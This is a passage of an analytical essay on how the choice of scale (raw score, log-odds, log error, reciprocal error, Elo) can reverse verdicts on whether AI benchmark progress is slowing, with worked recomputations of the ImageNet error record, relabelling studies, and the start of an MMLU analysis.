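# When a change of scale reverses the verdict on whether AI progress is slowing or accelerating

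## How a change of scale can reverse the verdict on progress

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that different AI systems attempt under the same rules. A system's score is usually the percentage of items it gets right. Analysts plot these scores against the systems' release dates and judge from the shape of the curve whether progress is speeding up, holding steady or slowing down. Their conclusion depends on the units of the vertical axis as well as on the scores.

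Suppose the best system on a test scores 70% in one year, 85% the next and 94% the year after. The gains are 15 percentage points and then 9, so progress seems to have slowed by two fifths. The same scores can be converted to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share of answers that are right divided by the share that are wrong. They become 0.847, 1.735 and 2.752, with gains of 0.89 and then 1.02, so progress accelerated on this scale.

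A harder test can produce the opposite result. Scores of 10%, 20% and 35% give gains of 10 and then 15 percentage points, an acceleration. In log-odds, the gains are 0.81 and then 0.77, a slight slowdown. Acceleration here means the change in the yearly gain from one period to the next, and a reversal occurs when its sign differs between two scales applied to the same scores.

Sarah Constantin had written that image recognition was "slowing down" because gains in percentage accuracy were shrinking. She withdrew the claim in *more on progress in image recognition* (2017) after replotting the data as the negative logarithm of the error rate. On that scale, the record for ImageNet, a large image-labelling test, looked like a straight line. She reasoned that a score with a maximum of 100% has to flatten out as it approaches the maximum, however quickly the remaining errors disappear.

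### The scales and what equal progress means on each

Let p be the raw score, the fraction of items that the system answers correctly. Equal progress on this scale means the same number of extra correct answers per hundred items, however many the system failed before. The error rate is 1 − p, so a gain of nine percentage points in the raw score is a fall of nine percentage points in the error rate. Switching between the two therefore can't reverse the verdict, as long as changes are still measured in percentage points.

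The log-odds, or logit, of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)). A score of 85% means the odds that the system gets an item right are 5.67 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 5.67 is 1.73. On this scale, equal gains multiply the odds by the same factor. Each one-unit gain multiplies them by about 2.72, so three such gains take a system from 50% to 73%, then to 88%, then to 95%. The scale is symmetrical around 50%, so moving from 10% to 20% counts as much as moving from 80% to 90%.

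Scores of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts missing benchmark scores from known ones, moves such scores slightly inwards before converting them. The size of this adjustment matters a good deal when measuring a trend. Replacing a perfect score with 99.5% gives log-odds of 5.29, while replacing it with 99.9% gives 6.91. The choice between the two is arbitrary, but the difference is larger than either yearly gain in the opening example.

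Log error is the logarithm of the error rate, ln(1 − p). Analysts usually put a minus sign in front of it so that it rises as systems improve. Equal progress on this scale means the same proportional cut in errors, so going from 30% wrong to 15% counts as much as going from 2% to 1%. Each halving is worth 0.69. Engineers express the same idea as the "number of nines", where 90% reliability is one nine and 99% is two. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses this scale to study how the gap between expensive and cheap AI models develops. The reciprocal of the error rate, 1/(1 − p), is a steeper scale. It gives the average number of items per mistake, and equal progress on it means adding the same number of items per mistake.

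In the Elo system, which comes from chess, the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The system is based on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a strength and sets a player's chance of winning at their own strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. As Fogelson and colleagues point out, Elo is this strength on a logarithmic scale. A test score can be converted to Elo by treating every item as a game against the test, so a system that gets 85% right is rated 301 points above the test. Equal progress again means multiplying the odds by the same factor, about 1.78 for every 100 points.

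On a single test, therefore, Elo points are log-odds multiplied by 173.7. The two can no more disagree about acceleration than feet and metres can. (Ratings that draw on many tests or many opponents need a further assumption, the link function, which is the curve that turns a difference in ratings into an expected score.)

| Scale | A score of 85% | Gains, 70% to 85% to 94% | Gains, 10% to 20% to 35% |
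|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, in points | 85 | 15, then 9 | 10, then 15 |
| Error rate, in points | 15 | −15, then −9 | −10, then −15 |
| Log-odds | 1.73 | 0.89, then 1.02 | 0.81, then 0.77 |
| Minus log error | 1.90 | 0.69, then 0.92 | 0.12, then 0.21 |
| Reciprocal of the error rate | 6.67 | 3.3, then 10.0 | 0.14, then 0.29 |
| Elo points above the test | 301 | 154, then 177 | 141, then 133 |

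Minus log error gives the same verdict as log-odds on the high-scoring series and the same verdict as the raw score on the low-scoring one. This is because log-odds equal minus log error plus ln p, and ln p is close to zero for a system that gets nearly everything right (−0.06 at 94%) but far from zero for a weak one (−2.30 at 10%). An analyst who reports using "a log scale" therefore needs to specify which one, because the two most common log scales give opposite verdicts on the low-scoring series.

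### The condition for a reversal

A little calculus shows when the verdict flips. Let y(t) be the score at time t, y′ its rate of gain and y″ its acceleration. Let g be the new scale, which can be any smooth function that rises with the score. By the chain rule the rate of gain on the new scale is g′(y)·y′. Differentiating once more gives the acceleration:

g′(y)·y″ + g″(y)·(y′)²

The first term is the old acceleration multiplied by g′, the rate at which the new score changes with the old one. Since g rises with the score, g′ is positive and this term keeps the sign of the old acceleration. The second term remains even when the old acceleration is zero, because an improving system moves into a part of the scale where each old point is worth more or fewer new points than before.

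Dividing by g′ leaves the sign unchanged and makes the condition easier to read. Acceleration on the new scale has the sign of

y″ + (g″/g′)·(y′)²

The verdict reverses when the added term has the opposite sign to y″ and is larger in magnitude. The choice of scale affects the result only through the ratio g″/g′.

For log-odds, g′ is 1/(p(1 − p)) and g″ is (2p − 1)/(p²(1 − p)²), so the ratio g″/g′ is (2p − 1)/(p(1 − p)). This ratio is zero at a score of 50%, positive above it and negative below it, so converting to log-odds adds acceleration to series above 50% and removes it from series below. For minus log error the ratio is 1/(1 − p), which is always positive, so this conversion always adds acceleration. For the reciprocal of the error rate the ratio is 2/(1 − p), twice as large.

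The opening example can serve as a check. Around 85%, the score was rising by about 12 points a year (24 over two years), while the yearly gain fell by 6 points. The log-odds ratio at 85% is 5.49, and 5.49 × 0.12² is 0.079, or 7.9 points, which more than offsets the fall of 6 and makes the sign positive. In the low-scoring series, the yearly gain grew by 5 points around a score of 20%, where the ratio is −3.75. With an average pace of 12.5 points a year, the added term is −5.9 points, slightly more than enough to cancel the 5-point increase and turn the acceleration into a slowdown. These figures are approximate because the calculus is less accurate over yearly steps this large, but they give the right sign in both cases.

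The largest slowdown that can disappear on the log-odds scale grows with the square of the pace. At 85%, a series rising by 12 points a year can slow by up to 7.9 points without showing a slowdown in log-odds, compared with only 1.4 points for a series rising by 5 points a year. Reversals are therefore most likely where scores move quickly through the upper or lower part of the range, and a slow series near 50% will hardly ever produce one.

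Steady progress in log-odds can also appear as slowing progress in percentages. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) derives that, for a logistic curve, the rate of gain in the score equals the rate of gain in log-odds multiplied by q(1 − q), where q is the current score. A system that improves by a constant one unit of log-odds a year therefore gains at a rate of 25 percentage points a year when its score is 50%, 9 points at 90% and 1 point at 99%.

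There is some evidence that real scores behave like this. The paper fitted both a logistic curve and a straight line (against the logarithm of time) to early results and compared their predictions of 90 later averages. The typical error was 2.50 points for the logistic curve and 2.83 for the straight line, and the logistic curve did better in eight of ten task categories. This modest advantage in fit does not establish that equal steps of log-odds are equal steps of ability.

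For three scores at equal intervals of time, the condition has an exact version that needs no calculus, based on the third score that would count as steady progress. On the raw scale, that score is the second score plus the gain from the first score to the second. In log-odds, it is the score whose odds equal the square of the second odds divided by the first. In log error, it is the score whose error rate equals the square of the second error rate divided by the first.

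After scores of 70% and 85%, steady progress would require a third score of 100% on the raw scale, 93.2% in log-odds, 92.5% in log error and 90% on the reciprocal of the error rate. The actual third score was 94%, so progress slowed on the raw scale and accelerated on the other three. A slowdown on the raw scale was practically certain before anyone ran the third test, because even a perfect score would only have matched the earlier pace. If faulty questions put the real ceiling below 100%, it was entirely certain. After scores of 10% and 20%, steady progress would require 30% on the raw scale and 36% in log-odds, so the third score of 35% shows acceleration on the raw scale and a slowdown in log-odds.

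If the scores are not evenly spaced in time, each gain first has to be divided by the number of months or years it took. Otherwise an early release will look like a slowdown and a late one like a speedup.

Much more often, a change of scale affects the size of a finding but not its direction, as in AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. AlexNet, a neural network, mislabelled 16.4% of the images in the 2012 ImageNet competition, when no entrant in the two previous years had got below 25%. AI Impacts found that this jump was worth three years of earlier progress in the raw error rate, four in log error and six in the reciprocal of the error rate. That is the order one would expect from the ratios above (zero, 1/(1 − p) and 2/(1 − p)). The jump was well ahead of trend on all three scales. The underlying trend is very short, as AI Impacts acknowledge, so the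 exact figures deserve little weight.

### Gaps between two systems

The same reversal can happen when we compare two systems instead of two periods. Suppose a leading model improves from 80% to 95% while a cheaper one improves from 60% to 85%. The gap between them halves in percentage points, from 20 to 10, but grows in log-odds, from 0.98 to 1.21. The same four scores therefore show the cheaper model catching up on one scale and falling further behind on the other.

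Fogelson and colleagues compare a developer whose spending on training computation grows exponentially with one whose spending stays constant, where both benefit from better hardware and algorithms. They prove that the gap between the two eventually shrinks to zero on any measure that rises with computation and has an upper limit, such as a percentage score. But if errors fall as a power of the computation used, as is usually assumed, the gap keeps growing when measured by the logarithm of one over the error rate, which has no upper limit. The theorem covers only the long run, so even on a bounded measure the leader can pull further ahead for years before the gap closes.

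### What no change of scale can alter

Some findings are safe from all of this. They hold on every scale that rises with the score, including scales that nobody has yet proposed:

- The order of the scores. If one system scores higher than another on the raw scale, it also does so in log-odds, in log error and in Elo points. The date on which a series first passed a given score is equally fixed.
- The direction of each step, including a step of zero. A series of 70%, 85% and 85% has slowed down on every scale, and a series of 70%, 70% and 85% has sped up on every scale.
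- Which of two series crossed the same score interval faster. If one line of models took two years to get from 60% to 80% and another took one year, the other was faster on every scale, because both covered the same distance whatever its length in the new units.
- Which of two gains is larger when one contains the other. A rise from 40% to 60% is larger than a rise from 45% to 55% on any scale, since it includes all of the smaller rise and something more.

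Comparing two series on the same interval shows their relative speed without any assumption about units, as long as both series come from the same test given under the same conditions.

Acceleration within a single rising series never has this protection, because successive gains cover different stretches of the scale (70% to 85%, then 85% to 94%) that meet at one point but do not overlap. Any three rising scores can be made to show either slowing or acceleration by choosing a suitable increasing scale. For example, the three scores here keep their order whether they are relabeled as 0, 1 and 1.5, which makes progress slow, or as 0, 1 and 3, which makes it accelerate.

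### Ordered scores and equal intervals

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by the transformations that leave them intact. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, remains intact under any transformation that preserves order. An interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, allows only a change of unit and zero point, x′ = ax + b. By Stevens's test, a scale is not an interval scale if it still serves its purpose after someone squares or cubes its values.

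Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, called a numerical statement meaningful if and only if its truth stays the same under every transformation the scale permits. One of their examples has the same form as a claim about acceleration, because it compares the change in temperature from yesterday to today with the change from today to tomorrow. With readings of 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the rises are 19 and then 20 degrees. In Celsius they are about 10.6 and 11.1. The second rise is larger on both scales, and the ratio of the first rise to the second is 0.95 on both.

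The formula for reversals also shows that changing only the unit and zero point does not change any verdict on acceleration, because g is then a straight line, g″ is zero, and the added term vanishes. If g is curved anywhere, some series passing through that region will get a different verdict. Raw scores and log-odds are related by a curve, so they cannot both be interval scales of the same ability.

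An analyst can tell whether progress has accelerated with slightly less than a full interval scale. Suppes and Zinnes describe hyperordinal scales, which fix the order of the differences between values as well as the order of the values. In their example, they replace 1, 2, 4 and 8 with 1, 2, 5 and 15. The gaps change from 1, 2 and 4 to 1, 3 and 10, so they keep the same order. Such a scale would not be enough to say by how much progress had accelerated.

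Defenders of the raw score can fairly object that a percentage is a count of correct answers, and that counting is the firmest kind of measurement. If the share of correct answers rose by 15 points and then by 9, those figures are enough to describe how the test results changed. They need further support when someone uses them to describe how the ability behind the answers changed.

Psychologists have dealt with the same step in experiments on people. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that response probabilities are interesting only insofar as they reflect some underlying theoretical quantity. Drawing conclusions from them therefore requires stating how the probability maps onto that quantity.

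How an AI benchmark maps ability to scores depends heavily on which items its designers included. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the example of FrontierMath, which then had 300 hard mathematics problems. A 20-point gain means 60 newly solved problems, but the same gain could reflect a real advance in mathematical ability or just one skill that earlier models lacked and 60 similar problems all required. The post therefore accepts benchmarks as a rough way to rank models and record milestones, but not as evidence that progress is slowing or that a new model was a major jump. Fogelson and colleagues similarly observe that researchers often choose a metric because it ranks models correctly, and that typically nobody requires the distances between its values to mean anything in particular.

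Switching to log-odds does not remove this objection, because a different selection of items would have given different odds. It also replaces the assumption that every percentage point is worth the same with the assumption that every doubling of the odds is. Either assumption may be reasonable for a given purpose, but the order of the scores is not enough to decide between them, so it cannot by itself show acceleration.

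Any test for acceleration requires a choice of scale, and it helps if the analyst states that choice. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* states it for the time horizon, a measure by the research organisation METR of the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI take the natural logarithm of the horizon before looking for a change of pace, on the grounds that progress is then approximately linear. For a logarithm, g″/g′ is −1/y, which always subtracts from the measured acceleration. If the horizon doubles every year from one hour to two and then to four, it gains one hour and then two, so it accelerates in hours, but its logarithm gains 0.69 each year. On this scale, progress accelerates only if the doubling time shortens.

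## Recomputing the ImageNet error record

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge was an annual contest that included an image classification task from 2010 to 2017. Entrants trained their systems on about 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories, such as "red fox" or "water bottle". They then submitted predicted labels for a separate set of test photographs (100,000 in 2014) whose correct labels the organisers kept secret.

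Many photographs show several objects but carry only one label, so the organisers let a system guess five categories for each photograph. Top-5 error is the share of photographs whose label was not among the five guesses, while top-1 error counts only the system's first guess. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the two measures ranked the entries in the same order. From 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error because it was simpler.

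The table gives the winning error among entries that used only the supplied training photographs. Russakovsky and colleagues list the winners up to 2014. The later figures come from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* by He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), ImageNet's 2016 results page and *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017).

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error, % | Fall in points | Gain in minus log error | Gain in 1/error |
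|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2 | | | |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8 | 2.4 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | 16.42 | 9.4 | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.74 | 4.7 | 0.34 | 2.4 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.66 | 5.1 | 0.57 | 6.5 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 13.0 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 5.4 |
| 2017 | WMW (SENet) | 2.25 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 11.0 |

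From 2012 to 2015, the error rate fell by 4.7 points, then 5.1, then 3.1, so progress slowed overall. The fall in log error grew each year, from 0.34 to 0.57 to 0.62. Most of that growth came in 2014, when progress also sped up in points, so the two scales give opposite verdicts only for 2015.

After 2015, progress slowed in log error too. The gains of 2016 and 2017 add up to 0.46, less than the gain of 2015 alone. Log-odds lead to the same conclusions, with gains of 0.39, 0.62, 0.66, 0.18 and 0.29 from 2013 to 2017. On the reciprocal of the error rate, the gain fell from 13.0 in 2015 to 5.4 in 2016, then rose to 11.0 in 2017.

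This change of pace is easy to miss on a chart. A straight line fitted to the eight log errors accounts for 98% of their variance, which explains why Constantin could see a straight line in such data. But the yearly gains range from 0.09 to 0.62. A good fit is weak evidence of a steady pace, because a series that rises every year will usually lie close to some straight line.

The organisers mixed the two ways of counting. The chart in ImageNet's *ILSVRC2017 overview* (2017) shows the raw error for all eight years, but it labels the last two drops as proportional cuts of 16.7% and 23.3%, calculated from rounded scores. Both drops were less than one percentage point, so they look more substantial as proportional cuts. The chart doesn't label the proportional cuts for 2014 and 2015, which were larger, at 43% and 46%.

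### Noise and uneven dates

The two scales disagree about a change small enough to be affected by chance. Russakovsky and colleagues resampled the test photographs to see how much each score could vary, and their 99.9% interval for the 2014 winner's error rate runs from 6.40% to 6.92%. At 6.40%, log error would have fallen by 0.61 in 2014 and 0.58 in 2015, a slowdown.

Comparing 2013 with 2015 is safer. Even at the least favourable ends of the published intervals, log error fell more in 2015 (by 0.58) than in 2013 (by 0.39), while the error rate fell less (by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 4.0).

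The contests were also not exactly a year apart. Russakovsky and colleagues published the 2014 results by September of that year, and He and colleagues published the 2015 winner about 15 months later, in December 2015. Over that time, the 2015 gain averages about 2.5 points, or 0.50 in log error, per year, which is lower than the 0.57 for 2014 but well above the 0.34 for 2013. The reversal therefore holds when 2015 is compared with 2013, but not when it is compared with 2014.

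ImageNet (2016) released the next results sooner, on 23 September 2016, and ImageNet (2017) scheduled the final ones for 5 July 2017. From December 2015 to July 2017, log error fell by about 0.29 a year, so the slowdown remains after correcting for dates. It disappears on the reciprocal scale, because the number of photographs systems classified per mistake rose by about ten a year both before and after December 2015.

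Records set between contests provide another check. *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning* reported a test error of 3.08% in February 2016, halfway through the 34 months from September 2014 to July 2017. Log error fell by 0.77 in the first half and 0.31 in the second. The reciprocal of the error rose by 17.5 and then 12.0, so progress slowed on that scale too this time. Progress in log error therefore slows late with either set of milestones, but the verdict on the reciprocal scale depends on which milestones the analyst picks.

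### How far AlexNet ran ahead of the trend

The largest fall in points came in 2012 with AlexNet. AI Impacts found leads of three, four and six years over the trend for this jump, and the first three winning scores are enough to reproduce them. Dividing the 2012 gain by the 2011 gain gives the number of years the jump would have taken at the old pace. Subtracting the one year that passed between the contests gives the lead.

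| Scale | Gain, 2010–11 | Gain, 2011–12 | Years at the old pace | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error, in points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Minus log error | 0.089 | 0.452 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| 1/error | 0.330 | 2.214 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

AI Impacts transformed the data because they did not expect the raw error rate to fall in a straight line. They reasoned that going from 50% wrong to 49% should be easier than halving an error rate of 2%, although both remove one percentage point. If progress is to be treated as linear, they argue, it is better to use a scale where there is some reason to expect a straight line.

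The scores from the two contests before AlexNet can't be used to choose a scale, because two points lie on a straight line on any scale.

Only two contests came before AlexNet's, so the size of the jump also depends heavily on the 2011 winner's score, and a one-point change in that score can matter more than the choice of scale. If the 2011 winner's error had been one point lower, AlexNet would have been 1.5 years ahead in raw error and 3.2 years ahead in the reciprocal. If it had been one point higher, the leads would have been 6.4 years and nearly 12 years, the latter above the ten-year mark that AI Impacts used for a large discontinuity.

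An error of that size is quite possible, since the test was changing. The organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011, partly because some, such as "New Zealand beach", were hard to locate within a picture, and they changed others in 2012. Russakovsky and colleagues consider the years comparable because the contest stayed the same size, but the new categories may not have been equally difficult.

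One can show that AlexNet stood out without using a trend. The runner-up in 2012 had an error of 26.2%, almost ten points higher than AlexNet's on the same photographs and slightly higher than the 2011 winner's.

### Top-1 accuracy after the contest

The classification track ended after 2017. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) says the track had essentially served its purpose by then. Researchers kept reporting top-1 accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, whose labels are public.

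Joining the top-5 and top-1 records would produce a false change of pace. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* reports both errors for ResNet-152 and the later SENet-154 under the same conditions. Top-1 error fell from 23.0% to 18.7%, and top-5 error from 6.7% to 4.5%. Log error therefore fell by 0.21 for top-1 and 0.40 for top-5, so switching from top-5 to top-1 would make the pace of progress appear to drop by about half.

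AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) makes a typical claim of a slowdown. Citing a public chart of scores, it says that performance kept climbing up to 2020, "though slower than earlier". It also reports that machines took three years, from 2012 to 2015, to go from the level of an untrained person (a median of 81% right among five volunteers) to that of a trained annotator (94.9% right).

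*Batch Normalization* reported a top-5 error of 4.82% in February 2015, below the human annotator's 5.1%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* credits ResNet, which came later, with being the first to pass that level. The date when machines passed the annotator is the same on any scale, but it cannot show whether progress slowed afterwards, because there was no further human level to reach.

Top-1 scores allow a more direct test. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) lists the accuracy of about thirty networks. AlexNet (2012) got 56.4% right, ResNet-152 (2015) 78.2% and NoisyStudent (2019) 88.4%. The average gain fell from 7.3 points a year between 2012 and 2015 to 2.5 points a year between 2015 and 2019.

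In log-odds, the rate of progress fell from 0.34 a year to 0.19, so the slowdown remains after the conversion, although it is milder. Progress accelerated only on the reciprocal of the error rate, from 0.77 to 1.00 a year.

Within the second stretch there is no sign of further slowing. A ResNeXt-101 network reached 85.4% in 2018, so log-odds rose by 0.16 a year from 2015 to 2018 and by 0.26 over the following year. Yearly dates are coarse for so short a period, but AI Impacts' verdict depends on what "earlier" refers to, because progress in that year was slower than in 2012–2015 but not slower than in 2015–2018.

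The training data also changed, because ResNeXt-101 was trained on photographs outside the supplied set, which the contest's main track did not allow. Around the start of 2020, the best listed network that used no outside data reached 84.2% accuracy, six points above ResNet-152. That is a yearly gain of about 0.10 in log-odds and 0.43 on the reciprocal scale. Under rules similar to the contest's, then, progress slowed on every scale, including the one that had shown acceleration.

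Later results also suggest that progress slowed in log-odds. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on the same photographs in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. EffNet-L2, the kind of network behind the NoisyStudent record, got 89.8% right, and the newer EVA-02 got 91.3%. The difference is 0.18 in log-odds. Even if only three years separated the two models, that would be 0.06 a year, about a third of the 2015–2019 pace. The ten models are not a list of record holders, so the true pace may have been somewhat higher.

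### Faulty labels and the slowdown

All these scores measure agreement with labels that are sometimes wrong. The slowdown may be an artefact, with faulty labels holding down the scores of systems that are still improving. If so, correcting the labels should make the slowdown milder.

Beyer and colleagues produced data that can test this. They collected proposed labels from a set of networks, then had five people judge the proposals for each of the 24,889 photographs on which the networks and the original label did not all agree. The new labels, called ReaL for "reassessed labels", often include several valid categories for one photograph. A system counts as right if its first choice is any of them. They dropped the 3,163 photographs left with no valid label.

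On ReaL, AlexNet got 62.9% right, ResNet-152 84.8% and NoisyStudent 90.6%. The yearly gains can be recomputed for both sets of labels:

| Gain per year | Original labels, 2012–15 | Original labels, 2015–19 | ReaL, 2012–15 | ReaL, 2015–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 7.3 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 1.4 |
| Log-odds | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Minus log error | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 1/error | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1.00 |

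Relabelling made the slowdown in log-odds sharper, from a 45% fall in pace with the original labels to a fall of about two thirds with ReaL. It also turned the acceleration on the reciprocal scale into a slowdown, so with ReaL all four scales show progress slowing.

Beyer and colleagues found the same pattern across all the networks on their list. Each extra point of accuracy on the original labels corresponded to 0.86 points on ReaL among the weaker half of the networks, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

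They attribute part of the difference to networks learning patterns in the original labels. Most photographs labelled "desktop computer", for example, also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A system that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the original label about 30% of the time, but NoisyStudent matched it 71% of the time. It had evidently learned which of the valid labels the original dataset tended to use. This raises its score on the original labels without improving its recognition of what is in the picture.

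A newer and larger relabelling supports this explanation. Seven trained annotators working with Volkov and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set, with suggestions from models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the photographs showed objects from several categories, and 3.8% showed nothing from the 1,000 categories.

The new labels raised the score of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, by 5.1 points, but raised EVA-02's score by only 0.05 points. They also cut EVA-02's lead over EffNet-L2 from 0.18 to 0.10 in log-odds.

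EVA-02's scores show how far a system can learn the mistakes in the original labels. The new labels reject the original label on 4,150 of the 48,114 photographs that contain a valid category. EVA-02 agreed with the original label on 91.3% of the total, but its correct answers on the other photographs account for at most 88.5%. It must therefore have reproduced the wrong label on at least 1,370 photographs, about a third of those 4,150.

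This makes it risky to correct for a ceiling. The original labels are right on 91.4% of those 48,114 photographs. If an analyst took 91.4% as the highest possible score and counted errors from there, EVA-02 would have almost no errors left, and its gain over EffNet-L2 would rise from 0.16 to about 3.5 in log error. That acceleration would be spurious, because a system that reproduces wrong labels can score above 91.4%.

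Label faults also seem to hide some progress. On the 28,685 photographs whose only valid label matches the original one, EffNet-L2 scored 96.0% and EVA-02 scored 96.9%, a gain of 0.27 in log-odds. That is about one and a half times the gain with the original labels on all valid photographs. However, these photographs are probably easier than average, and a gain of 0.27 over three years is still only 0.09 a year.

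The new labels also have weaknesses. Accepting any of several labels makes a test more lenient, so Volkov and colleagues warn against comparing their scores directly with older ones. Their annotators were not experts on animal species, and the models' suggestions may have influenced them. The share of photographs with several valid labels also varies considerably between audits. Volkov and colleagues put it at 11.0% in the label-error study that Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller published in 2021, 14.9% in ReaL and 33.3% in their own work.

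Wrong labels affect the top-5 record less, because a system with five guesses can often include both the true category and the wrong label. Russakovsky and colleagues found five wrong labels in a sample of 1,500 and estimated that 0.3% of all labels were wrong. They found these while examining the mistakes of a person and of GoogLeNet, so they could have missed wrong labels that both had included among their five guesses.

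In the extreme case where faulty labels caused all the errors left in 2017, we can subtract that 2.25% from every earlier score. The gain in log error would still fall from 1.21 in 2015 to 0.58 in 2016. For the slowdown to disappear over the whole period from December 2015 to July 2017, faulty labels would have to account for about 1.7 percentage points of error, which is three quarters of the 2017 winner's errors and nearly six times the early estimate. The large relabelling does not rule out a share that high, because it covered the validation photographs and scored only first choices.

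### Error against computing power

So far the horizontal axis has been time, but researchers also plot error against the computation used to train a system, which changes what a straight line on a log scale means. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) fitted this relationship for several tasks and extrapolated it to error rates that nobody had reached. Even on the more optimistic of its two models, an ImageNet error of 5% would take 100,000 times more computation. This must refer to top-1 error, since top-5 error had fallen below 5% in 2015.

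Suppose error starts at NoisyStudent's 11.6% and falls as a power of the computing used, which gives a straight line when both are on log scales. Going from 11.6% to 5% takes slightly more than one halving. Under the projection, each halving would require about 13,000 times as much computing.

Equal steps in log error would then multiply the computing required by the same factor, but each further percentage point removed would take a larger factor than the last. Going from 11.6% to 10.6% would take 3.4 times the computing, and going from 6% to 5% would take 12 times.

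For log error to fall at a steady pace over time, computing would therefore have to grow exponentially. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the computing used in training doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2015, compared with every 20 months before that. A 100,000-fold increase is 16.6 doublings, which would take a little over eight years at the faster rate and almost 28 years at the slower one. The relationship between error and computing would be the same in both cases. If computing budgets grew more slowly, progress over time would slow on every scale, even though error still fell along the same line as computing increased.

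*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* concludes that deep learning could not reach such targets along its current path. It also cites a theoretical lower bound at which computing grows only with the fourth power of performance. If performance means the reciprocal of the error, each halving of the error would take 16 times as much computing at that bound instead of 13,000 times as much, so better methods could in principle overturn the forecast.

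The labels pose a separate problem for the 5% target. By Volkov and colleagues' count, only 87.9% of the original validation labels are right, so a system that named only objects really in the picture would have an error of at least 12.1%. NoisyStudent was already slightly below that in 2019. A system could reach 5% on those labels only by reproducing a large share of the mistakes, so a forecast that extends the line to 5% would also be estimating what it takes to reproduce them.

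## Recomputing language-model scores on MMLU

Large language models have a well-known series of scores on a test called Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU). *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test, which covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected its 14,079 test questions, each with four options, from practice exams and other free sources. Guessing gives 25%. Crowd workers without special training got 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated, partly by educated guess, that experts in each subject would get about 89.8%.

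MMLU is now mainly of historical interest, because the best models had passed 92% by the end of 2024. Comparisons in 2026 rely more on harder tests and on composites such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 42 benchmarks into a single score per model, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (May 2024)*. But in 2024 MMLU was central to a public argument about whether progress had stalled, and enough of the scores are still available to redo the analysis.

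### Marcus's argument and the replies

In an April 2024 blog post, *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, responded to Ethan Mollick's claim that the models' capabilities double every 5 to 14 months. Marcus pointed out that the study behind the claim had instead found that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months.

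Marcus then plotted the MMLU accuracy of four OpenAI models: GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-4 and the newly released version of GPT-4 Turbo. Accuracy jumped hugely from GPT-2 to GPT-3, jumped again from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and rose very little in the 13 months after that. He called this "tentative evidence for the hypothesis of diminishing returns".

He raised the main objection himself, which is that a model at 85% cannot gain another 30 points. Statisticians call this problem restriction of range. He added that benchmarks are imperfect, that a score of 100% might mean a model had memorised the answers, and that the practical ceiling might be 95%. His "gut sense" was that models had not yet reached the real ceiling, so he still took the flat stretch as a genuine sign of diminishing returns.

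To avoid the ceiling, he made a second chart using scores on Connections, a *New York Times* puzzle in which players sort 16 words into four groups of four. He estimated that bright people get 90% or more, and no model came close. Scores rose a lot from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 but only modestly from GPT-4 to two versions of GPT-4 Turbo. He also noted that five to seven recent models had roughly matched GPT-4 but none had clearly surpassed it, and that models still invented facts and made stupid errors.

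A month earlier, Tunguz (2024) had read the MMLU scores in a similar way. *What Happens When AI Performance Asymptotes?* lists OpenAI's scores up to GPT-4 and predicts that performance will soon level off, "at least on this metric".

One reader who replied to Marcus suggested converting the scores to odds. A score of 54% gives odds of about 1.17, 85% gives 5.7 and 87% gives 6.7. The reader considered the step from 85% to 87% only a slight improvement, but said that 93%, with odds of 13.3, could fairly be called about twice as good as 87%. Another reader had been thinking of halvings of the error rate, which could also go on forever, but doubted that the original talk of "doubling" was based on any such definition.

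### The scores and how the models were tested

The table gives the main scores in the series with their log-odds. The last column uses log-odds adjusted for a ceiling of 95%.

| Model | Release | MMLU, % | Test method | Log-odds | Log-odds, 95% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 32.4 | fine-tuned | −0.74 | −0.66 |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | 43.9 | few-shot | −0.25 | −0.15 |
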